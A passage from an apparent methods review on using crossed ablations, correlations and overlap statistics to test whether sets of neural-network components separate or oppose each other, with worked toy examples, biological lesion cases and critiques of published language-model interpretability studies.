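Shuffling results within groups preserves differences between the groups but breaks up any structure inside them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) relates a score for each layer to how well an intervention works there. It shuffles results within groups of related tests, which breaks up the similarity between neighbouring layers, so it also calculates a partial correlation that controls for layer. Heads in the same layer that do the same job raise a similar problem, because they are closer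 to one observation than to several independent ones.

A permutation test can be significant even when the effects are not anti-correlated. *Randomization Inference* (2024) explains that shuffling gives an exact test of independence, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation. If 102 of 1,024 heads have large effects on both behaviours, in unrelated directions, and the rest have none, the true correlation is zero. The effects are still not independent, because a head that strongly affects X also strongly affects Y. Since only those 102 heads contribute to the correlation, it varies about three times as much from sample to sample as it does across shuffles. A two-sided test at the 5% level would therefore be significant about half the time.

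*A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) describes the remedy for Pearson's correlation and develops one for Spearman's. The researcher divides each observed or shuffled correlation by an estimate of its own standard error that allows for this kind of dependence, then compares the observed result with the shuffled ones. With enough components, the false-positive rate returns to about 5%.

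A few heads can produce the whole correlation. Michel and colleagues tested 96 heads in one part of the translation model and found only eight whose removal had a statistically significant effect on translation quality, which improved in four of those cases. In an invented model with 1,023 heads whose effects are pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, adding one head with an effect of −1 on one behaviour and +1 on the other produces a Pearson correlation of about −0.7 but leaves the Spearman correlation near zero. The researcher should repeat the calculation without the five or ten most influential heads, and again without each layer in turn. If the correlation disappears, the finding concerns those heads and not the network's components in general. It may still be important, since one head can be enough to make two behaviours conflict.

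The sign of the correlation can also differ between models. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) correlated two scores across attention heads, one for resemblance to human brain activity and one for representing concepts. The correlation was positive in every Llama model and every base Qwen model, but negative in Phi-4 and every Qwen model with further tuning. Neither score is an ablation effect, but the result is a reason not to generalise from one model.

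### Combining overlap, correlation and crossed ablations

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, used all three kinds of evidence. They studied how language models classify a text after seeing labelled examples, and distinguished attention heads that recognise the possible labels ("recognition heads") from those that pick the right one ("learning heads"). Recognition heads had less overlap and a weaker rank correlation with learning heads than with induction heads.

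Those two results are hard to interpret on their own. The score for learning heads has the recognition score as its denominator, so it falls when the recognition score rises, unless the numerator rises too. The recognition heads also lie deeper in the network, which by itself would reduce the overlap.

The ablations are more informative. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were possible labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Removing the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% and the share of possible labels by only about 10%. This supports the view that the two sets do different jobs, but neither ablation improved the behaviour linked to the other set, so there is no sign that they oppose each other.

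When the three kinds of evidence disagree, only crossed ablations can establish that two *sets* oppose each other.

In the table below, a correlation is "clearly negative" if it is significant in the within-layer test, its size exceeds a minimum chosen in advance, and some components support one behaviour and work against the other. A "near zero" correlation counts as evidence only if the reliabilities are high enough that a real correlation would have shown up. The ablation results must also pass the tests for the effect table, including the comparison with matched random controls.

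| Overlap | Correlation over all components | Crossed ablations | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Positive | All four effects negative | Shared substrate |
| Near-disjoint | Positive | All four effects negative | Both sets support both behaviours; the selection rule or cut-off may explain the low overlap |
| Near-disjoint | Near zero | Own effects negative, cross effects negligible | Separate sets without opposition |
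| Below chance | Near zero or slightly negative | Own effects negative, cross effects negligible | Separate sets that share fewer components than chance predicts, still without opposition |
| Any | Clearly negative | Own effects negative, both cross effects positive | Mutual opposition, also visible in single components |
| Any | Near zero or positive | Own effects negative, both cross effects positive | Mutual opposition that depends on a few components, or on components that can replace one another |
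| Any | Any | Own effects negative, exactly one cross effect positive | One-way opposition |
| Any | Clearly negative | Own effects negative, no cross effect positive | Some components have opposed effects, but the sets do not oppose each other |
| High | Clearly negative | Ablating either set harms X and improves Y | Selection probably ignored the signs; select the sets again with signed scores |

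## Why removing one set can improve the other behaviour

If ablating set A reliably improves behaviour Y, and by more than ablating matched random sets does, A may have been suppressing Y. Y could also have improved because the ablation removed a rival answer, changed the scale of the residual stream, or caused later components to overcompensate for the damage. Or both sets may push a single hidden variable in opposite directions. Further experiments can distinguish these explanations, and most need only a few more runs.

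### Loss of a competitor

When several answers compete, removing one makes the others more common, even if nothing was suppressing them. *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive* (Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine, 2023) described an early case in an image classifier built from 24 small recurrent networks. One of these, the "global workspace", exchanged signals with all the others, which were not connected to each other. The classifier processed each picture pixel by pixel, assigned it one of ten labels, such as "deer" or "ship", and was right 62.6% of the time.

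Without subnetwork 9, the classifier mainly lost the ability to recognise deer. Without subnetwork 18, it never output "cat" or "dog", and it labelled most animal pictures "deer". These results are nearly opposite, as if subnetwork 18 had been sending a "not deer" signal.

Ennis and colleagues then removed both subnetworks. The number of "deer" answers returned to normal, but the classifier recognised only 254 of the 1,000 deer and still never answered "cat" or "dog". The damage from the two removals had largely added up instead of cancelling. In another test, they cut only each subnetwork's connections to the output, leaving its signals to the workspace intact. "Deer" answers depended largely on the output of subnetwork 9, and "cat" and "dog" answers on that of subnetwork 18. They concluded that the classifier answered "deer" too often because it had lost the rival answers "cat" and "dog".

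This is plausible, but subnetwork 18's output connections could also have lowered the score for "deer" directly. Cutting them would then remove this effect along with the support for "cat" and "dog". Measuring the "deer" score before softmax, with and without the connections, would show whether it did. If the score stayed the same, subnetwork 18 was not lowering it directly.

The more recent *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) uses an unrelated third answer to check for this problem. It studied Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. The models had to complete sentences that introduced two people, such as Mary and John, and stopped just before naming the person John gave a drink to. Early in training, they preferred the repeated name, John, to the correct one, Mary. At its worst, the smallest model favoured the correct name in only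 31.7% of cases.

Dahiya and Blondin selected attention heads that seemed to cause the error and replaced their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name. On new names and sentences, this raised the right name's logit relative to the repeated name's by 0.18 to 0.80 in four models. They also compared the right name's logit with the higher of the repeated name's logit and that of a name not in the prompt. This difference also rose in all four models, but the 95% interval excluded zero in only two.

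The logit difference between the right name and the repeated name can rise simply because the repeated name's logit has fallen. Suppose the logits are 1 for the right name, 3 for the repeated name and 0 for an unrelated name. If the repeated name's logit drops to 1.5 and nothing else changes, this difference rises from 1 − 3 = −2 to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The difference between the right name and the unrelated one stays at 1, so it is a better test of whether the right name itself gained.

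Tokens also compete for a head's attention. The head's attention weights add up to 1, so if an ablation reduces a later head's attention to one token, the other tokens receive more. Y's logit can then rise even though no component was writing against it. To test for this, the researcher can hold the attention weights of later heads at their values from the intact model during the ablation.

### Active suppression

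A set suppresses behaviour Y if its output lowers the logit of Y's answer, either directly or through later components. Removing the set should then raise that logit relative to the logit of an unrelated answer. Putting back only the suppressing part of the set's output should undo the increase.

The best-studied example is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, analysed in detail. Given the text "All's fair in love and", the model handles the next word in three steps:

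1. Earlier components predict "love", because it has already appeared in the text.
2. The head detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. It writes against "love" in the residual stream, which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

The head's weights fit this account. For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. McDougall and colleagues also built a version of the head that could only suppress copying. It preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, measured against a baseline that replaced the head's direct contribution with its average.

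Heads that suppress the copied name in sentences about Mary and John also tend to work against the correct continuation of a repeated random string. Ablating these heads could therefore improve copying even on prompts where no other behaviour competes with it. That would be evidence that these heads oppose copying, but to establish opposition in the other direction, one would also have to show that the copying heads suppress whatever these heads support.

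McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in models larger than GPT-2 small. Dahiya and Blondin later traced how suppression develops during training. Early in training, when the smallest Pythia model preferred the repeated name, the head that later suppresses that name gave it less than 1% of its attention. In three models, transplanting the suppressing head's final weights into the early version produced between 35% and 68% of the improvement that the model would make by the end of training. Seeing the predicted change after adding a suppressor is useful evidence because it does not rely on removing anything.

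Components can also write in opposing directions for reasons unrelated to any conflict between behaviours. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, especially in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern. Where the pattern occurred, it was present on nearly all tokens, so opposing writes are weak evidence that the behaviours the components support conflict.

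### Rescaling by normalisation

Before the unembedding, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. This division can make two components look opposed even when they do not interact.

Suppose the stream is the sum of two contributions at right angles, one of length 3 that supports X and one of length 4 that supports Y. The stream has length 5 by Pythagoras' theorem. After division by this length, X's readout is 3/5 = 0.6 and Y's is 4/5 = 0.8. If the researcher removes the first contribution, the stream has length 4, and Y's readout rises to 4/4 = 1.

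| | X's readout | Y's readout |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| First contribution removed | 0 | 1.0 |
| Second contribution removed | 1.0 | 0 |
| First removed, factor frozen at 5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Second removed, factor frozen at 5 | 0.6 | 0 |

The ordinary ablations produce the full pattern of mutual opposition, with own effects of −0.6 and −0.8 and cross effects of +0.2 and +0.4. To correct for this, the researcher records the factor for every prompt in the intact network and reuses it in the ablated one. Both cross effects then disappear, as the last two rows show, leaving a double dissociation.

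Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a general formula for a head whose output reaches only the end of the network:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the factors before and after the ablation, "logit" is the intact logit, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's own contribution to that logit. In the example, the first component contributes nothing to Y, so $\Delta DE = 0$ and the change is (5/4 − 1) × 0.8 = 0.2.

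Rushing and Nanda measured the factor for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer. Removing the head shrank the factor, which amplified the remaining logits, on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting it. They therefore recommend either freezing the factor or avoiding zero ablation.

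Rescaling also affects answers unrelated to X and Y. A factor of 1.25 turns a lead of 2 logits into a lead of 2.5, and a deficit of 2 into a deficit of 2.5. If rescaling is the whole explanation, the model should also improve on neutral tasks it already does well, and do worse on prompts where the intact model preferred a wrong answer.

Transformers usually also normalise the stream before each attention block and MLP. If freezing the final normalisation factor does not remove the improvement, the researcher can freeze the earlier factors too. However, a frozen factor no longer matches the ablated stream, so later layers may receive inputs of an unusual size. It is best to report the result with and without freezing.

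### Self-repair that overshoots

When a researcher removes a component, later ones often change their output in a way that makes up for some of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this self-repair by removing whole layers from a model with 7 billion parameters and testing it on 1,209 factual prompts. They separated two quantities:

- The *direct effect* is the change in the answer's logit when every other component keeps its intact output.
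- The *total effect* is the change when later components can respond, as in an ordinary ablation.

"The Hydra Effect" reports two kinds of response to removing an attention layer. A later attention layer promoted the answer more strongly, and late MLPs that normally reduced the top answer's logit reduced it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

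Partial repair makes a component look less important, but repair must exceed the damage to turn a loss into a gain. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads in several models and defined self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to an answer's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit instead rises by 0.1, self-repair is 0.6. Repair was incomplete on average, but it varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens it exceeded the damage and improved the model's prediction.

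Copy suppression is one source of self-repair. When McDougall and colleagues removed three heads that copied the right name in GPT-2 small, two suppressing heads had less to suppress. These two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Other heads, called backup heads, began to copy the name.

A later layer that reverses part of what an earlier one wrote has a similar effect. If a component adds 1 to a logit and the next layer subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the component lowers the logit by only 0.3. Removal would raise the logit only if the next layer subtracted more than 1. Patrawala and colleagues found that the strength of the correction depends on how much the previous layer wrote, and that the next layer reverses some parts of that output almost completely. Removing those parts should change little, so it is unlikely to improve the other behaviour.

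To test for overshooting, the researcher removes A while holding all later components at the outputs they had in the intact network. If A directly supports Y, removing it now makes Y worse instead of better. A could still suppress Y indirectly by making later components suppress it more strongly, so "overshooting repair" and "indirect suppression" can describe the same measurements.

An improvement in Y after A is removed may not reflect how the network normally operates. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can push a network into states that no input would produce, where later components may behave erratically. To check for this, the researcher can reduce A's output by 5% or 10% instead of removing it. If Y improves steadily as A's output shrinks, A was probably suppressing Y in the intact network. If Y improves only when A is completely gone, the gain may be an artifact of the ablation.

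### Choosing between the explanations

The tests can share the same prompts and ablation code:

| Explanation | Further test | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a competitor | Compare Y's answer with an unrelated answer | The difference between their logits does not change |
| Rescaling | Freeze the normalisation factor | The gain disappears |
| Direct suppression | Freeze the factor and hold all other components at their intact outputs | Y still gains, relative to an unrelated answer |
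| Suppression through later components | Hold all later components, then release them a few at a time | The gain disappears, and returns when certain components can respond |
| Overshooting self-repair | Hold all later components at their intact outputs | The gain turns into a loss |
| One hidden variable | Ablate A, B and both together | All results lie on one falling curve |

More than one explanation can be right. If a gain of 0.12 nats falls to 0.08 when the rescaling factor is frozen, and to 0.03 when the later components are frozen as well, rescaling accounts for a third of the gain and the later components for much of the rest. These shares depend on which the researcher freezes first, because the effects interact.

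### When one hidden variable is enough

Removing one set can also improve the other behaviour if the two sets push a single internal quantity, such as a decision threshold, in opposite directions. Dunn and Kirsner (1988) showed in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can produce even a double dissociation.

Suppose a model's reliance on its prompt is a single variable between 0 and 1. Recall of facts is perfect up to 0.6 and then declines, while copying is poor near 0 and perfect from 0.4 upwards. The intact model is at 0.5 and does both perfectly. Removing set A moves it to 0.9, which harms recall and spares copying. Removing set B moves it to 0.1, which harms copying and spares recall. This is a double dissociation, even though both behaviours depend on the same variable. If neither behaviour had been perfect in the intact model, the same shifts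 would have produced mutual opposition, because each removal would have harmed one behaviour and improved the other.

The argument from patients HM and KF against a single resource assumes that performance never improves as the resource shrinks. A variable that helps one behaviour and harms the other violates that assumption.

State-trace analysis tests whether two readouts depend on a single variable, without assuming which way that variable acts. The researcher plots the readout for X against the readout for Y, with one point for each condition. If both readouts depend on one variable, and each only rises or only falls as that variable increases, all the points lie on a curve that only rises or only falls. Dunn and Kirsner call any other pattern a *reversed association* and regard it as better evidence for separate processes than a dissociation.

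By this standard, the effect table for mutual opposition is not evidence of two processes. Removing A lowers X and raises Y, and removing B raises X and lowers Y. On a plot of Y against X, a falling curve can always pass through these two points and the point for the intact network. A shared substrate can provide stronger evidence. If removing A changes X and Y by (−0.60, −0.15) and removing B changes them by (−0.15, −0.60), no curve that only rises or only falls can pass through both points and the intact network at (0, 0).

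More conditions are therefore necessary, and ablating both sets together is especially informative. The earlier toy network had two components, $a = b = 2$, with readouts $x = a - 0.5b$ and $y = b - 0.5a$. It is possible to build a second network with the same effect table in which both readouts depend only on $v = a - b$. Let

$$x = f(v), \quad y = f(-v), \quad f(v) = \begin{cases} 1 + v & \text{if } v \le 0 \\ 1 + v/2 & \text{if } v > 0 \end{cases}$$

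| Condition | Two separate quantities: $x$, $y$ | One hidden variable: $x$, $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Half of $a$ removed | 0, 1.5 | 0, 1.5 |
| $a$ removed | −1, 2 | −1, 2 |
| $b$ removed | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Both removed | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Removing one component, partly or completely, gives the same results in both networks, and only removing both components distinguishes the networks. In the one-variable network, the two removals cancel and the readouts return to their intact values. In the other network, both readouts fall to 0. This result is far from the falling curve through the other points, which passes through $y = 1.5$ at $x = 0$.

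Mutual opposition already rules out a rising curve, so the researcher needs only one pair of conditions between which both readouts clearly move in the same direction. The natural pair is the intact network and the joint ablation, and it should be chosen in advance. Each readout has to pass its own test, as in the intersection-union test for the effect table.

A joint ablation can also lower both readouts through general damage, which would count as another variable in the plot but not as evidence for two separate abilities. The researcher should therefore compare the joint ablation with matched random sets of the combined size and check performance on the neutral task. Reducing the strength of the joint ablation also helps, because it limits general damage.

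If every point lies on one falling curve, A and B still oppose each other in the sense of the effect table, because removing either set improves the other's behaviour. But the simplest explanation is then that the two sets push a single setting in opposite directions, and the researcher should not claim two separate mechanisms.

### Objections to inferring structure from lesions

A well-known objection comes from a network that the psychologist David Plaut analysed in 1995, which pronounced 40 written words by way of their meanings. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains how damage at two places produced a double dissociation. Removing connections between the letters and the next layer mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to a group of "clean-up" units, which helped the network settle on a meaning, mainly impaired the reading of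 concrete words.

Concrete words had more features of meaning in this network, so they made more use of the clean-up units, while abstract words depended more on the direct route. The double dissociation was real, but both parts of the network handled both kinds of word, so it would have been a mistake to infer one module for abstract words and another for concrete words.

Bullinaria replies that the two places did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, which is what a double dissociation should reveal. He thinks the only disagreement is over whether to call them "modules", and he suggests avoiding the word. This reply is adequate for claims about the effects of ablations, but claiming that a set is *dedicated* to a behaviour would require testing many other behaviours.

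Another objection is that some double dissociations are accidents. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and argued that they were the two tails of a bell curve. If a researcher damages a network at random many times, some lesions will happen to harm X more and others Y more, and picking one lesion from each tail produces a double dissociation.

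Small networks are especially prone to this. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 units in the middle layer. In the smaller network, a single unit's contribution to an output was often much larger than the sum of all the contributions, because large positive and negative terms cancelled. Removing one unit could therefore greatly raise or lower that output. With more units, the apparent double dissociations became single ones.

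Held-out prompts and matched random sets guard against such accidents. A pair picked from the tails of a bell curve should not stand out from the random sets, and apparent effects that were noise should shrink on new prompts.

Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, argues that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to reveal structure, and that each case must be judged alongside other evidence. Davies largely agrees but does not see this as a special weakness of lesion studies, since no scientific evidence logically entails the theory that explains it. Models like Plaut's are useful because they give researchers more explanations to compare.

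Davies also notes that neuropsychologists usually assume that damage removes parts of a system without adding new ones, and that the remaining parts carry on as before, as far as the damage allows. An ablated network meets the first condition because its weights do not change. The second needs care because of self-repair. A backup head follows the same rules as before, but its input has changed, and this can make it do a job it was not doing in the intact network. Researchers can see how far this has happened by measuring the outputs of later components, which is rarely possible in patients.

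### Two cases from biology

In 1966, the neuroscientist James Sprague described cats that had lost visual cortex on one side of the brain and no longer responded to objects in the opposite half of their visual field. He then removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the gaze, on the other side of the brain. The cats began responding to objects in the blind half again. Cutting the fibres between the two colliculi had a similar effect.

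The usual explanation is that the cortex normally supports the colliculus on its own side. Without that support, inhibition from the other side keeps the colliculus from functioning, and the second operation removes that inhibition. Later experiments traced at least part of this inhibition to the substantia nigra, another midbrain structure, whose fibres cross between the two sides by the same route.

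An effect table would probably not have shown this interaction. A healthy cat already responds well to objects on both sides, so removing one colliculus could hardly improve its responses on either. The gain appears only after the first lesion. The same can happen in a network. If ablating B lowers Y by 0.40 nats, ablating A changes nothing, and ablating both lowers Y by only 0.10, then removing A improves Y by 0.30 once B is gone. This is evidence that A can suppress what remains of Y, but it does not meet the standard for opposition in the intact network, because the cross effect of A there is zero.

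The roundworm *C. elegans* illustrates a different problem. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them. Five pairs help control its direction of movement. By convention, AVB and PVC drive forward movement, while AVA, AVD and AVE drive backward movement. If the two groups were opposed, killing a "backward" neuron should lengthen forward movement.

Rakowski, Srinivasan and colleagues (2013), in *Synaptic polarity of the interneuron circuit controlling C. elegans locomotion*, used a laser to kill these and two related neurons in 17 combinations. Killing AVA cut the average time spent moving forward to about a tenth of normal and made the worms stop for longer. Killing PVC, supposedly a forward neuron, lengthened forward movement. Both effects are the opposite of what the neurons' usual roles would suggest.

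AVA also connects to the motor neurons for forward movement, which may be part of the reason. Rakowski and colleagues compared the results with a model of the circuit, trying 8,192 combinations of excitatory or inhibitory neurons and weak or strong inputs. In the best-fitting version, all seven neurons were inhibitory, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the measurements. A version with AVB excitatory fitted almost as well. The model supports a large role for inhibition, but with several adjustable parameters and 18 measurements, counting the healthy worms, it cannot establish whether each neuron is excitatory or inhibitory.

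If a researcher had put AVA in the "backward" set because of its reputation or its connections, the set's name would have suggested the wrong cross effect. Researchers give language-model components similar labels, such as "memory head" or "context head", often based on what the components attend to or write. Whether a component belongs in set A or set B depends on how removing it affects X and Y.

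## What published studies show

Researchers have claimed separation or opposition for several pairs of behaviours in language models. The same five questions apply to every claim:

- Did the researchers ablate both sets and measure both behaviours each time?
- Could one readout change without the other?
- Did matched random ablations have smaller effects?
- Did the researchers compare the overlap between the sets with chance?
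- Did they correlate signed effects on the two behaviours across components?

Most of these researchers wanted to show that components were separate or to steer a model, not to test for opposition. A missing test is therefore often not a flaw in the study, but it limits what we can conclude from the results.

### Recall and reasoning

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, ran crossed ablations on the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B. They used 30 recall questions, such as asking for the capital of France, and 30 reasoning questions. Some reasoning questions came from the International Linguistics Olympiad, where solvers work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences.

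To choose components, Fartale and colleagues compared each component's activity on the two kinds of question. They labelled 239 attention heads as specialised for recall, 219 as specialised for reasoning and 125 as mixed. They then disabled the layers, heads and neurons specialised for each task:

| Ablation | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
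| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components, equal in number | −2% | −2% |

Ablating each set affected its own behaviour much more than the control did, and affected the other behaviour about as much as the control did. This is the pattern of a double dissociation. Neither ablation improved the other behaviour, so there is no sign of opposition.

But the sample is very small. With 30 questions per task, one changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points, so changes of 2% and 3% must be averages over several runs. Fartale and colleagues give uncertainties of 3 and 4 points for own effects. If these are standard errors, and the cross effects are about as uncertain, the 90% interval around −2% runs from roughly −7% to +3%, so a small gain is still possible. The results also omit the intact model's accuracy. If it already answered nearly every recall question correctly, recall had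 little room to improve.

Each head could receive only one label, so the lack of overlap between the two sets is not evidence that they are separate. It is also unclear where the sets lie. According to the abstract, recall is in the early and middle layers and reasoning is in the deeper ones. In cross-validation, though, the layers that consistently specialised in reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those for recall included 19 and 25.

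It is also uncertain whether the second set supports reasoning. One sample question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. A model can answer by copying "Europe" from the question. Finally, the abstract refers to three families of models, but all the experiments the paper describes use Qwen2.5-7B.

### Language and three kinds of reasoning

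Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested for separation on a much larger scale in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks cover four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

Every problem has an alternative version with a different answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". Han and colleagues scored each MLP neuron by

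$$\text{score}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's value and $L$ is the logit difference between the two answers. A neuron scores highly if its value differs between the two versions and the model's preference is sensitive to that value. Han and colleagues kept the sign of the score and selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

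The average Jaccard index between the neuron sets of two tasks was 12.9% when the tasks came from the same domain and 3.0% when they came from different domains. Han and colleagues shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times and found that the difference was highly significant. This test does not compare either figure with the overlap of random sets, which is given in the last column below.

| Neurons selected per task | Same domain | Different domains | Two random sets |
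|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance, even though their sets are nearly disjoint at the stricter cut-offs. For two sets of 1,311 neurons, an index of 3.0% means about 76 shared neurons, compared with 1.3 expected by chance. The important neurons cluster in the middle and late layers, which raises the expected overlap, but even if they all came from the same tenth of the network, it would be only about 13 neurons.

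Han and colleagues then ran crossed ablations on all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. For each pair, they selected neurons on one task and replaced those neurons' values while the model worked on the other. The replacement values were the ones the same neurons had on the alternative version of the problem. The table shows the average loss of accuracy.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
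|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All pairs | 25.9% | 2.5% |

This is a demanding test because it never measures the effect on the task used to select the neurons. However, 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs come from formal reasoning, so that domain weighs heavily in the overall average of 25.9%. Weighting the four domains equally gives about 19%. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between 7.9% and 2.0% was not significant (p = 0.074).

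Part of the overlap within domains may come from the prompt format. Seven of the nine physical tasks share one template, and Han and colleagues scored the neurons at the last token before the answer, where a shared format could affect the scores. But they found that overlap reflected more than similar wording. GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

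The study gives strong evidence of separation, but it was not designed to detect opposition. Han and colleagues kept only problems for which the intact model answered both versions correctly. If they tested the ablations on those problems, accuracy started at 100% and could not rise. The averages also cover 1,490 pairs of tasks from different domains, so they would hide gains on a few pairs. If a neuron suppresses the right answer equally on both versions of a problem, swapping its values between them changes nothing. Han and colleagues repeated the ablations in one model using zeros and means as replacement values, which can reveal this kind of suppression, but they again reported average losses.

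In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) compared the components behind formal tasks, such as grammar and word forms, with those behind functional tasks, such as reasoning and factual knowledge. They found little overlap between the two groups, but also little overlap among the formal tasks. Low overlap between categories is evidence of two systems only if the overlap within each category is clearly higher. Han and colleagues did find higher overlap within language (9.9%) than between language and other domains (1.0%), even though they took two of their eight language tasks from the earlier study by Hanna et al. The studies may disagree because they used different models and counted different components.

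### Memory heads and context heads

In 2024, *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* made an explicit claim of opposition. The researchers told a model, for example, that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital of France. The model could answer "Paris" from memory or "Rome" from the context. They first scored each head $h$ by how sensitive the model's loss was to the head's output:

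$$I_h(D, a) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left|\, H_h \cdot \frac{\partial L(a)}{\partial H_h} \right|$$

Here $H_h$ is the head's output and $L(a)$ is the loss for answer $a$ on a set of prompts $D$. If $D_m$ contains the prompts that the model answered from memory, $D_c$ those that it answered from the context, and $a_m$ and $a_c$ are the two answers, the scores are

$$S_m(h) = I_h(D_m, a_m) - I_h(D_m, a_c) \qquad S_c(h) = I_h(D_c, a_c) - I_h(D_c, a_m)$$

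The researchers labeled the top 5% of heads by $S_m$ as memory heads and the top 5% by $S_c$ as context heads, which gives 60 of each among the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL. Memory heads tended to write the remembered answer into the stream, while context heads tended to write the answer from the context. The researchers suggested that the two roles were mutually exclusive.

These scores cannot establish that. Because of the absolute value, a head that strongly suppressed the remembered answer could also count as a memory head. Both scores are also difference scores, which tend to reduce the overlap between the two lists. Two random sets of 60 heads would share only three on average, and would share none about 4% of the time.

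For their main experiment, the researchers switched to a signed score. They replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt in which a placeholder hid the false answer, kept the other heads' outputs fixed, and measured

$$S_c(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[(P(a_c) - P(a_m))_{\text{intact}} - (P(a_c) - P(a_m))_{h\text{ replaced}}\big]$$

To calculate the matching score for memory, the researchers swapped the two answers and hid the country instead. To make a model rely on memory, they set the heads with the lowest memory scores to zero, and to make it rely on the context, they zeroed those with the lowest context scores. They used 200 separate questions to choose what share of heads to remove, from 1% to 15%.

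On questions about capitals, the results averaged over eight models were:

| | Answers from memory | Answers from context | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 49.7% | 50.3% | 0% |
| Heads that work against memory removed | 93.7% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Heads that work against context removed | 7.8% | 88.8% | 3.4% |

Read as an effect table, these results show mutual opposition with very large effects. Removing one set of components lowers context use by 47 points and raises memory use by 44. Removing the other set lowers memory use by 42 points and raises context use by 38.5.

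However, the two readouts are coupled, because each rate is a share of all answers. The first two rates add up to 100% in the intact models and nearly do after the removals, so the four effects contain little more than two independent measurements. The results show that removing a few heads can control which of two answers a model gives, but not that the heads behind one behaviour suppress the other.

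On some other datasets, the rates of context use and memory use did not add up to 100%, and the results look different. When Llama 2-13B had to name the continent a country is in, removing the heads that work against memory cut context use from 93.3% to 45.4%. Memory use rose only from 5.6% to 11.9%, and 43% of the answers matched neither source. In OPT-1.3B, removing the heads that supposedly work against context reduced context use on the same task from 80.8% to 44.1%. In both cases, removing the heads seems to have damaged the model more than it increased use of the intended source. The researchers compared their method with other ways of steering the models and of choosing heads, but not with removing random heads.

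### Recall when no other answer competes

A better test is to remove the heads that favour the context and measure recall on prompts without a false statement. Li, Chen and Tong published the figures needed for this test when they compared this pruning method with their own. The table shows how often three models gave the true answer before and after pruning, averaged over six kinds of fact.

| Model | No false statement | Short false statement | Long, persuasive passage |
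|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 78.1% → 61.2% | 11.3% → 41.1% | 0.2% → 42.4% |
| Llama 2-7B | 82.5% → 80.6% | 25.9% → 82.0% | 0.2% → 54.5% |
| Llama 3-8B | 78.7% → 80.7% | 11.0% → 78.1% | 0.4% → 39.2% |

The large gains appear only when a false answer competes with the true one. Without a false answer, recall fell sharply in Gemma and slightly in Llama 2, although both models had room to improve. The small average gain in Llama 3 comes mainly from questions about who wrote a book, where accuracy rose from 55.6% to 75.3%. Accuracy fell on three of the other five kinds of fact.

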